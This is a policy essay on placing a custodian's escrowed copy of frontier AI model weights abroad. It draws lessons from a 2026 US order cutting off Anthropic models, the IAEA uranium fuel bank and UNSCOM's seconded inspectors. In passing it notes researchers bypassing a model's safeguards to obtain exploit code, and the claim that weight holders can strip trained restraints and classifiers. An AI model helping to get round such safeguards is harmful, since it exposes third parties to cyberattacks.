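# Choosing a custodian for escrowed AI model weights

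## What a custodian of AI weights would hold and how to judge one

In a weight escrow, the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or the developer's government, leaves a copy of the model's weights with a third party, who hands it over only on agreed conditions. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them, along with the model's design and enough computing power, can run the model without anyone's permission. Escrow appeals to states that rely on models made and run abroad, because the company that runs a model, or that company's government, can switch it off. No such custodian appears to be operating, so anyone choosing one has to learn from bodies that have looked after other things, such as gold, uranium fuel and frozen money.

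### The June 2026 cutoff

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, a US developer, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. At 5:21pm Eastern Time on 12 June, the company received an order from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes an instruction to suspend all access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign staff.

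The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg News saw a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its requirement that Anthropic, until further notice, apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter was an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. Other agencies had not reviewed the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee in July that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

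Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for recipients on an annexed list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Anthropic restored the model for a set of US organisations. Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

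Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the affair to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code exploiting one. Anthropic adds that every other model it tested could write the same code. This is Anthropic's own account, and it was a party to the dispute. Still, nothing in the published record suggests that any foreign government did anything to provoke the order, which fits Leicht's view in *The Moonshot* (2026) that US allies lost access as collateral damage of domestic policy.

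The European Union's position was more unusual than an ordinary customer's. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic had told the European Commission around the end of May that it would admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing. The two sides were still negotiating terms when the order came. The EU then took its case to the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The Commission confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5 only on 10 September, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month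 delay*. ENISA waited about a hundred days in total, and the formal order accounts for only 18 of them.

Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios report reposted by Ya Libnan.

### What the vault would contain

In an escrow built for this situation, the depositor would be Anthropic or the US government, the beneficiary state would be the EU or one of its members, and the custodian would keep its vault in a host state. The two possible depositors can disagree, and a developer might well want to honour an escrow agreement when its government forbids it to. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describe how in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, after which the company went to court with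 mixed results.

It probably could not make the deposit without that government's consent. Handing over the weights is more clearly an export than letting a foreigner query the model over the internet. The Harvard Law Review essay treats access to weights as probably a release of technology. Lawyers dispute whether remote querying is an export, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three older Commerce opinions under which remote access to software is not. US law may also still apply to the copy of the weights after it leaves the country.

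The weights would fit on storage small enough for one courier to carry. A model with 1 trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, which fits on a single disk. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, so it would need 2.8 terabytes at the same precision.

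A custodian can keep the weights on a disk in a safe, but running such a model for a country requires a data centre that somebody has to have ready. Suppose that 10 million people each use 10,000 tokens (word fragments) a day. That makes 100 billion tokens a day, or about 1.16 million a second. If one server with eight AI chips produces 5,000 tokens a second, the country needs about 230 servers, or some 1,850 chips, running at full capacity around the clock, and two or three times as many to handle peak hours. These inputs are illustrative, and AI agents that work for hours on one task would push the total far higher.

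Four kinds of holding are possible, and they make very different demands.

| What the custodian holds | What release involves | What a thief or disloyal employee could take |
|---|---|---|
| A readable copy | Handing over a file | The whole model |
| An encrypted copy and its key | Unlocking the file, then handing it over | The whole model, if file and key are both within reach |
| A share of a key | Combining the share with those of other holders | Nothing usable from this custodian alone |
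| A running service | Opening accounts for the beneficiary state | Use of the model, or the weights after a break-in to the servers |

An unencrypted copy of the weights is the easiest to check and release, but the most damaging to lose. Encryption helps protect the copy from someone who steals the disk, but much less from an insider if the same institution keeps the key. A custodian that holds only a share of a key cannot open the deposit alone, and it cannot block a release if enough other holders cooperate.

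With a running service, unlike the other three, the weights never pass to the beneficiary state. The custodian runs the model and answers the beneficiary's requests, much as the developer did before the cutoff. A depositor would find this the easiest to accept. But the custodian would have to operate like a cloud company, with a power contract, thousands of chips to maintain and engineers on call, all in one place where a government can find it.

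### The custodian's tasks

The custodian's first task is to receive the deposit, which requires deciding what belongs in it. Weights are useless without the model's architecture, the design that determines how the numbers combine, and the software that runs it. A modern service also contains other parts. In Fable 5, smaller models called classifiers screen each request for dangerous content, and the service passes any request they block to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A full deposit of Fable 5 would therefore include several models and the code that connects them. The main weights alone would probably behave more like Mythos 5 than like the public product.

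The custodian next has to check that the deposit is real and complete. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, proves only that the file has not changed since the depositor sealed it, not that it was the right file. To check that, the custodian has to load the model onto suitable hardware, put a large set of test questions to it and to the developer's public service, and compare the answers. Since the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs, the comparison is statistical, and a slightly weakened copy might pass. The custodian has to do this before the weights are encrypted. If the depositor delivers an encrypted file and keeps the key until release, the custodian may spend years storing useless data without knowing it.

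The deposit then needs updating with each new version. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026), 12 weeks after Fable 5, and has since put its *Claude Fable 5.2* on sale. Each version requires another delivery and another round of checks, and probably another export licence. A depositor who wanted to undermine the escrow could do so just by delivering new versions late.

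Unlike gold, weights can be stolen by copying, which leaves the original in place, so an audit that finds the deposit intact doesn't show that it is still secret. The custodian has to monitor continuously who reads the file and where data flows, and assume it will never get a stolen copy back.

The last issue is when the custodian should release the weights, and the events of June show why release conditions are hard to draft. A drafter would have to decide whether Europe was cut off if American users lost the model too, and whether the cutoff ended for Europeans on 26 June, when Mythos 5 came back for US organisations only, or on 1 July. ENISA had an offer of access but no working account, and it later lacked Mythos 5.1 although the order had long since lapsed. A clause that covers only formal government orders would miss most of ENISA's hundred days, but one that covers every withheld version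 would trigger constantly, because developers now routinely stagger releases.

A custodian also needs to release the weights quickly. A three-week release procedure would have finished after the June cutoff ended. The beneficiary then needs somewhere to run the weights, and grid connections alone take an average of three years in Britain and India and three and a half in Germany and South Korea, according to The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China*. It also needs chips. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) describes a US rule of 19 November that extends licence requirements for advanced computing hardware to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A state could therefore obtain the weights under its escrow agreement and still need US permission for the hardware to run them.

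### How fast a deposit loses value

Once an open-weight model, which anyone can download for free, matches the deposited one, the beneficiary state gains little raw capability from the release of the escrowed weights. How long that takes depends on how far the best open models lag behind the best closed ones.

Let L be the lag in months, with four as a working figure, r the number of months between refreshes, and d the model's age in months when the depositor hands it over. The copy in the vault is then between d and d + r months old, and it beats the free alternatives only while it is younger than L. The share of time in which it offers no advantage is (d + r − L) / r, limited to between 0 and 1.

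| Age at deposit (d) | Refresh interval (r) | Share of time with no lead, lag of 4 months | Share of time with no lead, lag of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 3 months | none | none |
| 0 months | 6 months | one third | none |
| 0 months | 12 months | two thirds | one third |
| 3 months | 3 months | two thirds | none |
| 3 months | 6 months | five sixths | one sixth |

With a short lag, an annual deposit is close to pointless, and so is a quarterly one if the depositor waits three months before depositing each model.

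It is harder to say whether the lag is four months. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the figures widely cited but "proof-challenged". Some evidence suggests a shorter lag. In mid-July Kimi K3 ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark scores, behind Fable 5 and two configurations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Its developer, Moonshot, had announced it 37 days after Fable 5 came out and promised the weights by 27 July. But a rank does not measure the size of a gap, and composite scores can hide differences in the abilities that matter most. A security firm reported that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had equalled Mythos. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, observed that GLM-5.2 could spot many of the same vulnerabilities but showed no sign of chaining them into working attacks by itself.

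The newest evidence suggests the lag will grow. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, December 2026) reported that the November chip rule could push GLM-5.5 into 2027, and that Moonshot's major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it loses all its overseas computing power. Analysts it cites expect the gap with leading US models to widen in the near term. If they are right, the table's right-hand column applies and a deposit keeps its value much longer. It would be rash to design an institution around either number, since one regulation has moved this one within a year.

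A beneficiary state also loses more than capability in a cutoff. Hospitals and ministries build software around how a particular model behaves, and an old copy of that model keeps the software working where an equally capable replacement might not. Some governments would rather not fall back on Chinese models, and Kahn mentions the risk that Washington might bar American firms from using them. A deposited model that is only as capable as the free alternatives is still worth something to such users, though probably not the cost of a high-security vault.

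### Three difficulties with escrow

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider escrow as one way the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It would place money, assets or computing resources with a third party and forfeit them if it broke that promise. They call the idea speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to it today. They also identify three difficulties, some of which apply more than others to an escrow meant to guarantee access.

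One problem is deciding when to give the asset back. If the United States recovers its collateral on a fixed date, it can wait until then and do as it likes. Patell and Guest prefer an asset that can stay in escrow indefinitely while its owner keeps using it, such as AI chips housed abroad and operated remotely. Weights already have this property because the developer deposits a copy and keeps the original, so returning the deposit hardly matters in an access escrow. But a depositor planning a cutoff can still let refreshes lapse and wait, so that the beneficiary state receives outdated weights.

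Another question is how much to deposit. Collateral has to be large enough to deter but small enough to be politically acceptable at home, and a sum that is huge today might look trivial to a country made rich by powerful AI. Guaranteed access does not depend on deterrence, so nobody has to work out how large a deposit would keep the peace. The deposited weights only have to be good enough to run what the beneficiary depends on. But weights lose value as they age, in much the same way as collateral could. Patell and Guest suggest raising the collateral over time, and the equivalent for weights is replacing them with newer ones.

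The last difficulty is that a state with powerful AI might take its collateral back by force. Patell and Guest partly answer this by suggesting that the custodian could destroy the assets on noticing a violation, which would force the aggressor to attack its victim and the escrow at the same time. This backfires when the escrow is meant to guarantee access. The depositor already has its own copy and wants to keep the custodian's copy from reaching the beneficiary, so destroying that copy would give the depositor what it wants. The custodian has to protect access by releasing the weights quickly, or by having placed further copies or keys elsewhere. Armed seizure is also the least likely form of the threat, since a letter was enough in June.

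### Why a depositor state might agree

The obvious objection to a guaranteed release is that it gives away leverage, which the Trump administration plainly values. Another objection is safety. According to Kahn, researchers have shown that someone with the weights can always get around any restraint the developer trained into the model, and the screening classifiers are easy to remove. Commerce shut down Fable 5 over one narrow bypass, so it will be reluctant to license a copy from which the recipient could remove every safeguard.

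The best argument on the other side is commercial. Kahn reports that customers learned from the June controls not to count on American models for anything essential, and that many, especially in Europe, now want a fallback. The most capable fallbacks are Chinese. A credible escrow would make a closed American model safer to depend on, and so easier to sell. Microsoft faced the same pressure earlier and promised its European customers that it would challenge any government order to suspend service in court. An escrow would go further because it does not depend on winning the case.

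A locked copy of the weights that nobody sees unless a cutoff occurs is a modest concession compared with the open publication some Americans already support. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that US developers publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule in exchange for an antitrust exemption that lets them cooperate on security. The aim is to win back ground from Chinese developers, whom the institute already regards as the world's default source of open-weight models.

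Allies could also ask for an escrow in return for cooperating with the US on matters such as supply chains, though there is no sign yet that any has. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the US-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, in the same weeks that Washington was restricting their access to models.

As a model ages, its owner becomes more willing to deposit it, but the deposit becomes less useful. A deal is therefore possible only for models that are past their commercial peak but still ahead of the free ones. That window is narrow if free models lag by four months and workable if they lag by eight. The most likely agreement is probably a running service that keeps its safeguards and stays one version behind, since this gives the depositor most of what it wants and keeps the service available to the beneficiary.

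### Four tests for a custodian

**Technical competence** is the ability to perform the tasks above, most importantly to tell a genuine model from a damaged or weakened one and, where the custodian runs a service, to keep it running. Storage is easier than these tasks, and a central bank with excellent vaults may have no staff who can load the file.

**Security** is the ability to keep the weights from thieves, including the custodian's own employees. The usual yardstick comes from RAND, a US research organisation, for which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level names the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop:

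- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals who attack opportunistically, with modest resources.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading state cyber agencies, on the scale of a hundred specialists, a year and $10 million.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states, on the scale of a thousand specialists, several years and $1 billion.

A custodian of current frontier weights should aim for SL5, because a vault with models from several developers would be among the most valuable targets in the world. At the least, its security must match the developer's own, or thieves will target the custodian instead and no sensible depositor would sign. Older weights need less protection, as does a custodian that holds only a single key share.

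**Legitimacy** means that the depositor and the beneficiary states accept the custodian's right to decide, and would still accept it after a decision against them. It can come from a treaty, a balanced membership or a long record of fair dealing. Without it, the losing side will treat a release as theft or a refusal as betrayal, and respond accordingly.

**Exposure to pressure** is how easily the host state, the depositor's government or another power could use law, money, staff or troops to block, delay or force a release. The June letter is a useful benchmark because a single minister stopped a service worldwide within hours, using one confidential document and without review by other agencies. Anyone assessing a candidate should ask it who could send it such a letter and what would happen if it refused to obey.

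These tests can conflict. The people who best understand frontier models work for the developers, so a custodian that borrows its engineers from them gains competence but also takes on staff whose employer answers to the depositor's government.

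## The IAEA's uranium fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, owns 90 tonnes of uranium in a warehouse in eastern Kazakhstan. It will sell this uranium to a member state that can no longer buy reactor fuel anywhere else. This fuel bank is probably the closest existing case of an international agency holding an asset for states that fear losing their supply.

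### Why states wanted a fuel bank

Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which contains a few per cent of the isotope uranium-235 instead of the 0.7% found in nature. Few countries have enrichment plants, so the others buy abroad, and a supplier with a political grievance can stop selling to them. A country can protect itself by enriching its own uranium, but the equipment that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs.

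Proposals to put the nuclear fuel supply under international control go back to the 1950s, according to the International Peace Institute's *Nuclear Energy, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament* (2010), and gained new importance from 2003. Most of the later proposals would guarantee fuel to countries whose supply was cut off for reasons unrelated to weapons concerns. A US official told Horner, in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, that Washington's first priority was preventing the spread of weapons technology, while some other supporting governments simply saw an "insurance policy".

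A weight escrow could rest on a similar bargain. The beneficiary state would get insurance, and the United States would give its allies one less reason to build their own models or adopt Chinese ones. But the United States has much less to fear from a European language model than from a new enrichment plant, so it would probably offer less.

### Thirteen years from pledge to opening

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private US organisation, pledged $50 million in 2006, using a donation from the investor Warren Buffett, on the condition that IAEA member states add $100 million and the agency's Board of Governors approve the plan. NTI allowed two years for this, then extended the deadline three times. The United States pledged $49.5 million, the European Union up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million, according to Horner's *IAEA Board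 Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported in *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان* that the money covers about 20 years of operation.

That budget would be small for a custodian running a model as a service. At an illustrative $40,000 per AI chip, the 1,850 chips in the earlier example of a country with 10 million users would cost $74 million. Doubling the number of chips to handle peak hours would bring the cost to $148 million, leaving almost none of the $150 million for electricity. The chips would also need replacing long before the 20 years were over.

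The Board approved the bank on 3 December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. At the time, only Kazakhstan had shown interest in hosting it. Al Bayan attributes the country's appeal to its location, its Soviet-era nuclear industry and its decision in the early 1990s to give up the world's fourth-largest nuclear arsenal. The bank is in Oskemen, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, which already worked with uranium.

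The agency and Kazakhstan did not sign a host-state agreement until August 2015. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the agency also needed transit agreements with Russia, signed in June 2015, and China, signed in April 2017. The warehouse opened in August 2017. In 2018 the agency agreed to buy the uranium from Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom and France's Orano. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA buys LEU for fuel bank* describes this as the agency's largest procurement since its foundation in 1957. The first shipment arrived in October 2019 and the bank began operating on 10 December, 13 years after NTI's pledge and nine after the Board's vote. If a weight custodian took as long to set up, several generations of models would be released and replaced before it opened.

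The finished bank is small. The IAEA says its 90 tonnes of uranium fill 60 cylinders and could power a large city for three years. The agency owns the uranium but relies on Kazakhstan's authorities for the site's safety and security. The US official who spoke to Horner said the bank suited countries just starting out in nuclear power and was too small to matter to India.

### How a state would withdraw fuel

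The IAEA's own account of a withdrawal breaks down into six steps:

1. A member state applies. Exceptional circumstances must have disrupted the supply to one of its power plants, and it must have failed to obtain uranium on the market, from another government or by any other means.
2. The Director General, who heads the agency, checks the state's record. The state must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection. The agency's latest safeguards report must have found no diversion of declared material, and the Board must have no safeguards issue concerning that state under consideration.
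3. The Director General decides whether the request meets these criteria, and keeps the Board informed.
4. The state signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank.
5. The Ulba plant prepares the cylinders, which leave by train for a facility that can convert the uranium into fuel.
6. The state uses the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor. It may not enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on without the agency's agreement.

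The second step is the cleverest part of the design because it uses conclusions that inspectors already reach about each state every year for other reasons. This leaves the Director General little to investigate in a crisis and little room to invent an excuse. A weight custodian could copy this by certifying each beneficiary's security and data centres annually, well before any cutoff. The arrangement still depends on trust in the official who applies the criteria. NTI calls the Director General a neutral third party but accepts that states the agency criticises, such as Iran, may disagree.

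The last-resort rule in the first step would work badly for model weights. The June order was an exceptional circumstance, but it covered only two models from one company, and European users could still buy others, so a custodian using the fuel bank's criteria would have had to refuse a release. Enriched uranium from different suppliers is largely interchangeable, but software built around one model may stop working properly when that model is replaced. A weight escrow therefore needs to allow release when users lose access to a particular model, or at least when nothing else available to them could do the same work.

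Speed also matters less for uranium than for model weights. A reactor typically runs for a year or more between refuellings, which leaves time to apply to the bank, sign a contract, pay, and ship the uranium by train. A hospital whose software stops working the same evening it loses access to a model can't wait that long.

The bank also delivers its uranium as a raw material, uranium hexafluoride, which someone else has to turn into fuel. A state that received model weights but had no data centre would likewise need someone else to run them.

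### A reserve that nobody has used

No state appears to have withdrawn any uranium. The plant's operator said in August 2024 that nobody had asked for any since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). Al Bayan still reported a stock of 90 tonnes in May 2026.

The lack of withdrawals isn't a sign of failure, since the agency designed the bank for rare use and the ordinary market works well. The World Nuclear Association's *Ensuring Security of Supply in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle* claims that the market has never failed to keep the world's reactors running, though the association represents the companies in that market. The fuel bank is good evidence that an international agency can buy, own and store a sensitive asset on another state's territory. But because no one has withdrawn fuel, the bank's record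 doesn't show whether a Director General would release the asset while a powerful member was demanding that he refuse, which is the most important question for a weight escrow.

A weight custodian could reduce this uncertainty by sending each beneficiary a harmless test model once a year and checking that the keys, staff and data centre all worked. Practice shipments of uranium would be expensive. The drill would not show whether the person in charge would release the real weights under political pressure.

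### The fear of losing the right to enrich

Several developing states suspected that a guarantee of foreign fuel would become a reason to deny them their own enrichment plants. Article 4 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to pursue peaceful nuclear energy, and some early proposals for a fuel bank would have made recipients give up enrichment. Later proposals dropped this condition, but the suspicion remained. Some governments objected to any attempt to discourage a peaceful technology because of its alleged "sensitivity". The IAEA's staff replied that the agency's Board had already classed enrichment as a sensitive area.

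The agency replied more fully in its November 2010 plan. Member states' rights to develop their own fuel production "shall remain intact", as Horner quotes it, and a state does not have to renounce a national fuel cycle to qualify for the bank.

This seems to have weakened the opposition without turning opponents into supporters. None of the eight states that had voted against a similar Russian scheme in 2009 voted for the IAEA's bank a year later. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and the other three had left the Board. Some states were suspicious again when Britain backed a third scheme, in which a supplier state would promise not to interrupt enrichment services for non-commercial reasons. Eight states abstained on it, according to GPS Daily's *UN atomic watchdog approves nuclear fuel assurance proposal*. They included Peru and Singapore, which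 had both voted for the fuel bank.

Any state that aims to build its own AI would have the same worry about an escrow, and would want a written assurance that it could still train models, buy chips and use Chinese software after joining. By agreeing to such a clause, the depositor state would give up some of what it hoped to gain, as the United States did in 2010. It would probably lose more by leaving the clause out, because the states with the strongest AI programmes of their own would stay away and the escrow would look like a scheme to keep the others dependent.

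### Russia's reserve at Angarsk

Russia holds a larger reserve of 120 tonnes at a commercial enrichment centre in Angarsk, Siberia. The IAEA and Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, signed the agreement to set it up in March 2010, when the uranium was worth roughly $250 million, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Signed to Set Up a Low Enriched Uranium Reserve* (2010). Russia pays for the stock and its storage.

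The IAEA's Director General decides who may draw on Russia's reserve, using much the same criteria as for the bank in Kazakhstan. The customer pays in advance, and the uranium is shipped to the port of St Petersburg. According to Horner, ownership passes there from Russia to the IAEA and immediately to the customer. The IAEA then pays Russia.

Until the uranium reaches the port, it belongs to Russia and is on Russian soil. If Moscow refused to load the train, the Director General could protest that Russia had broken its agreement but could not deliver any fuel. The reserve therefore offers very little to a country that is afraid of Russia, though it can help one that has fallen out with another supplier.

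The equivalent for AI would be a vault in the United States from which an international official was entitled to order a release. It would be quick and cheap to set up. Russia planned to have its stock in place by the end of 2010, about a year after the Board's vote, whereas the IAEA's bank took nine years. Depositors would also like that the weights would never leave the country. But a letter like the one of 12 June would stop a release from the vault as easily as it stopped Anthropic's own service. A state that wants protection against American decisions should treat a US-based vault as a promise, like Britain's scheme or Microsoft's commitment to fight suspension orders in court.

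The bank in Kazakhstan does better on this test because the agency already owns the uranium, so nobody has to hand it over in a crisis. Its independence is limited, though, because the cylinders must cross Russia or China to reach most customers, and the transit agreements are only as reliable as those two governments. Weights are easier to deliver, since 1 terabyte takes a little over two hours to send over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. But a beneficiary would also need chips to run the model, and the US government has a hold over those, much as Russia and China have a hold over the fuel bank.

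### Where the comparison with weights breaks down

The most serious difference is how the custodian gets the asset. The IAEA held an open tender and bought uranium from two willing sellers, so it did not need the consent of whichever supplier might later cut off a customer. Frontier weights are not for sale in this way. A few developers, mostly in the United States or China, own them, and the custodian would have to ask for a deposit from the party whose behaviour it was insuring against. That party could refuse, attach conditions or stop sending updates. An agency could acquire open-weight models without anyone's permission, but the beneficiary could do the same.

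The ageing of model weights is almost as great a problem. The uranium that arrived in 2019 is practically as useful today as it was then. An agency that had stored a leading language model in 2019 would now have something like GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that nobody would want in an emergency. A weight bank would need newer models regularly, whereas the fuel bank only had to make one large purchase and store it.

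When a state withdraws uranium from the fuel bank, the agency has to buy more to replace it, whereas a custodian could release the same weights to twenty states and still have them. But copying also makes conditions harder to enforce. The agency can enforce its conditions on uranium because inspectors can weigh and count it. A beneficiary that had promised not to pass on a model could make a second copy, and no inspector would find anything missing. Conditions like those in the sixth step above would therefore be close to unenforceable for released weights, though workable for a service that the custodian runs itself.

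The two assets also differ in how much harm a thief could do. Low-enriched uranium needs a great deal of further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, which is one reason an existing industrial plant could house it. In May 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said that Kazakhstan was open to taking Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium if Washington and Tehran reached a deal, according to Shafaq News' *Kazakhstan open to holding Iran’s enriched uranium stockpile, says IAEA chief*. Specialists cited by Al Bayan warned that the bank could not simply take this uranium, because doing so would require a separate legal framework, purpose-built facilities and new money. If a uranium bank cannot easily extend its remit to more highly enriched uranium, governments should not expect an existing agency to take on AI weights through a short amendment. The bank's solution was to hold the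 less dangerous form of the material, and the AI equivalent would be an older model behind working safeguards.

### Proposals for an IAEA for AI

Many politicians want an AI agency modelled on the IAEA's inspectorate. On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a statement, published in full as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The statement asks UN member states to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It also calls for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

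The statement is not binding, and nothing in it would give the institution custody of weights or a duty to keep anyone supplied. The closest it comes is a general wish not to widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had signed by the following day (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), and more than 30 countries have backed it since. Kazakhstan signed, but the United States and China, which could authorise most of the valuable deposits, did not.

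Haydn Belfield's 2025 paper on four institutions for governing frontier AI proposes an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor national regulation, and a companion agreement under which only states with certified rules could import advanced chips. This partly resembles the fuel bank, because a state accepts inspection and gains access to something scarce. But the scarce resource is hardware, and the agency's job is still to monitor and certify.

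Several more initiatives followed in the autumn, and as reported they also concern testing, standards and capacity. On 9 November governments and AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed a call in Paris for independent evaluation and better incident reporting. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked at a summit in Barbados for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. The Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reported that the outcome was a political appeal with no firm funding and no evidence of American or Chinese support.

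Participants in Barbados proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Such a pool could still help an escrow by giving small states somewhere to run released weights, provided the chips' exporter had not kept the right to switch them off.

Supporters of an AI agency who want it to act as a custodian should seek that power when the agency is founded. When Russia presented its reserve to the IAEA's members in 2010, it called the project the first practical use of a basic provision of the agency's founding statute, according to the IAEA's record of the meeting. The statute had allowed the agency to supply nuclear material since 1957, but states took more than half a century to set up a standing reserve for it to draw on. An AI agency founded only to set standards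 and inspect would first have to persuade its members to let it act as a custodian.

An AI agency would also have to reconcile its duty to judge whether models are safe with its duty to release them on valid request. The IAEA's inspections help its fuel bank, because a clean record makes a state eligible. But an AI agency might judge a model too dangerous for wide use and then receive a valid request to release it. This conflict is realistic, since the June order grew out of a safety complaint. Assigning the two duties to separate officials, or accepting only models that had already passed the agency's tests, would reduce it.

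Staffing would be even harder. When the bank opened, the IAEA had more than sixty years of nuclear experience and could leave the daily handling to a plant experienced with uranium. No international body has a comparable staff for frontier AI. Guterres said in Barbados that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, are "not adequately equipped" for the shift of power to a few companies (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Much of the relevant expertise is at the AI developers and at national bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, whose expertise the British prime minister offered to the Paris initiative. A new agency would probably have to borrow its first engineers from them.

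## The UN inspectors in Iraq and the loyalty of international staff

A custodian that borrows its engineers has to trust people who work for someone else, as the United Nations did in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Governments lent UNSCOM almost all its experts. The commission got rid of many weapons, but in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies had also used it for their own spying. That December the Council replaced it with a body that hired its own staff.

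### Experts on loan

Many Security Council members expected UNSCOM to finish within about a year, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, which later replaced UNSCOM. The UN therefore had little reason to recruit a permanent staff of weapons specialists, and UNSCOM asked governments for people, equipment and money.

In Buchanan and Krasno's *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (2001), Ewen Buchanan, the commission's spokesman, explained that governments supplied the professional staff and went on paying them, an arrangement known as secondment. The UN paid salaries only to support staff, such as secretaries and accounts clerks. An inspector from the British army kept his army salary and received about $100 a day from the UN for his hotel and other local costs. France sent protective suits, Britain sent computers, the United States sent laboratory equipment, and Germany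 provided helicopter support.

UNSCOM found free experts hard to refuse because it was short of money. Its first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, complained that he spent much of his time raising funds. That changed after 1996, when UNSCOM began to receive 0.8% of the revenue from Iraq's UN-supervised oil sales and eventually took in more than it spent. It still relied on seconded staff, so the shortage of money may explain why it started using them but not why it continued.

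### Two eavesdropping operations

UNSCOM had trouble with divided loyalties from the start. In 1991 American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington until Ekeus stopped them. The commission came to need much more intelligence in 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected and it became clear how systematically Iraq had been hiding its weapons. The units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam, so anyone who listened to their radios to learn about the hiding would also learn a good deal about his security.

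Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer working as an inspector, suggested that Israeli intelligence provide commercial radio scanners for inspectors to carry. Ekeus approved the plan in 1996. Inspectors recorded coded radio traffic and had it delivered by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding, according to a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999 that Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. The results came too late to catch anyone moving weapons, but they helped UNSCOM understand Iraq's methods.

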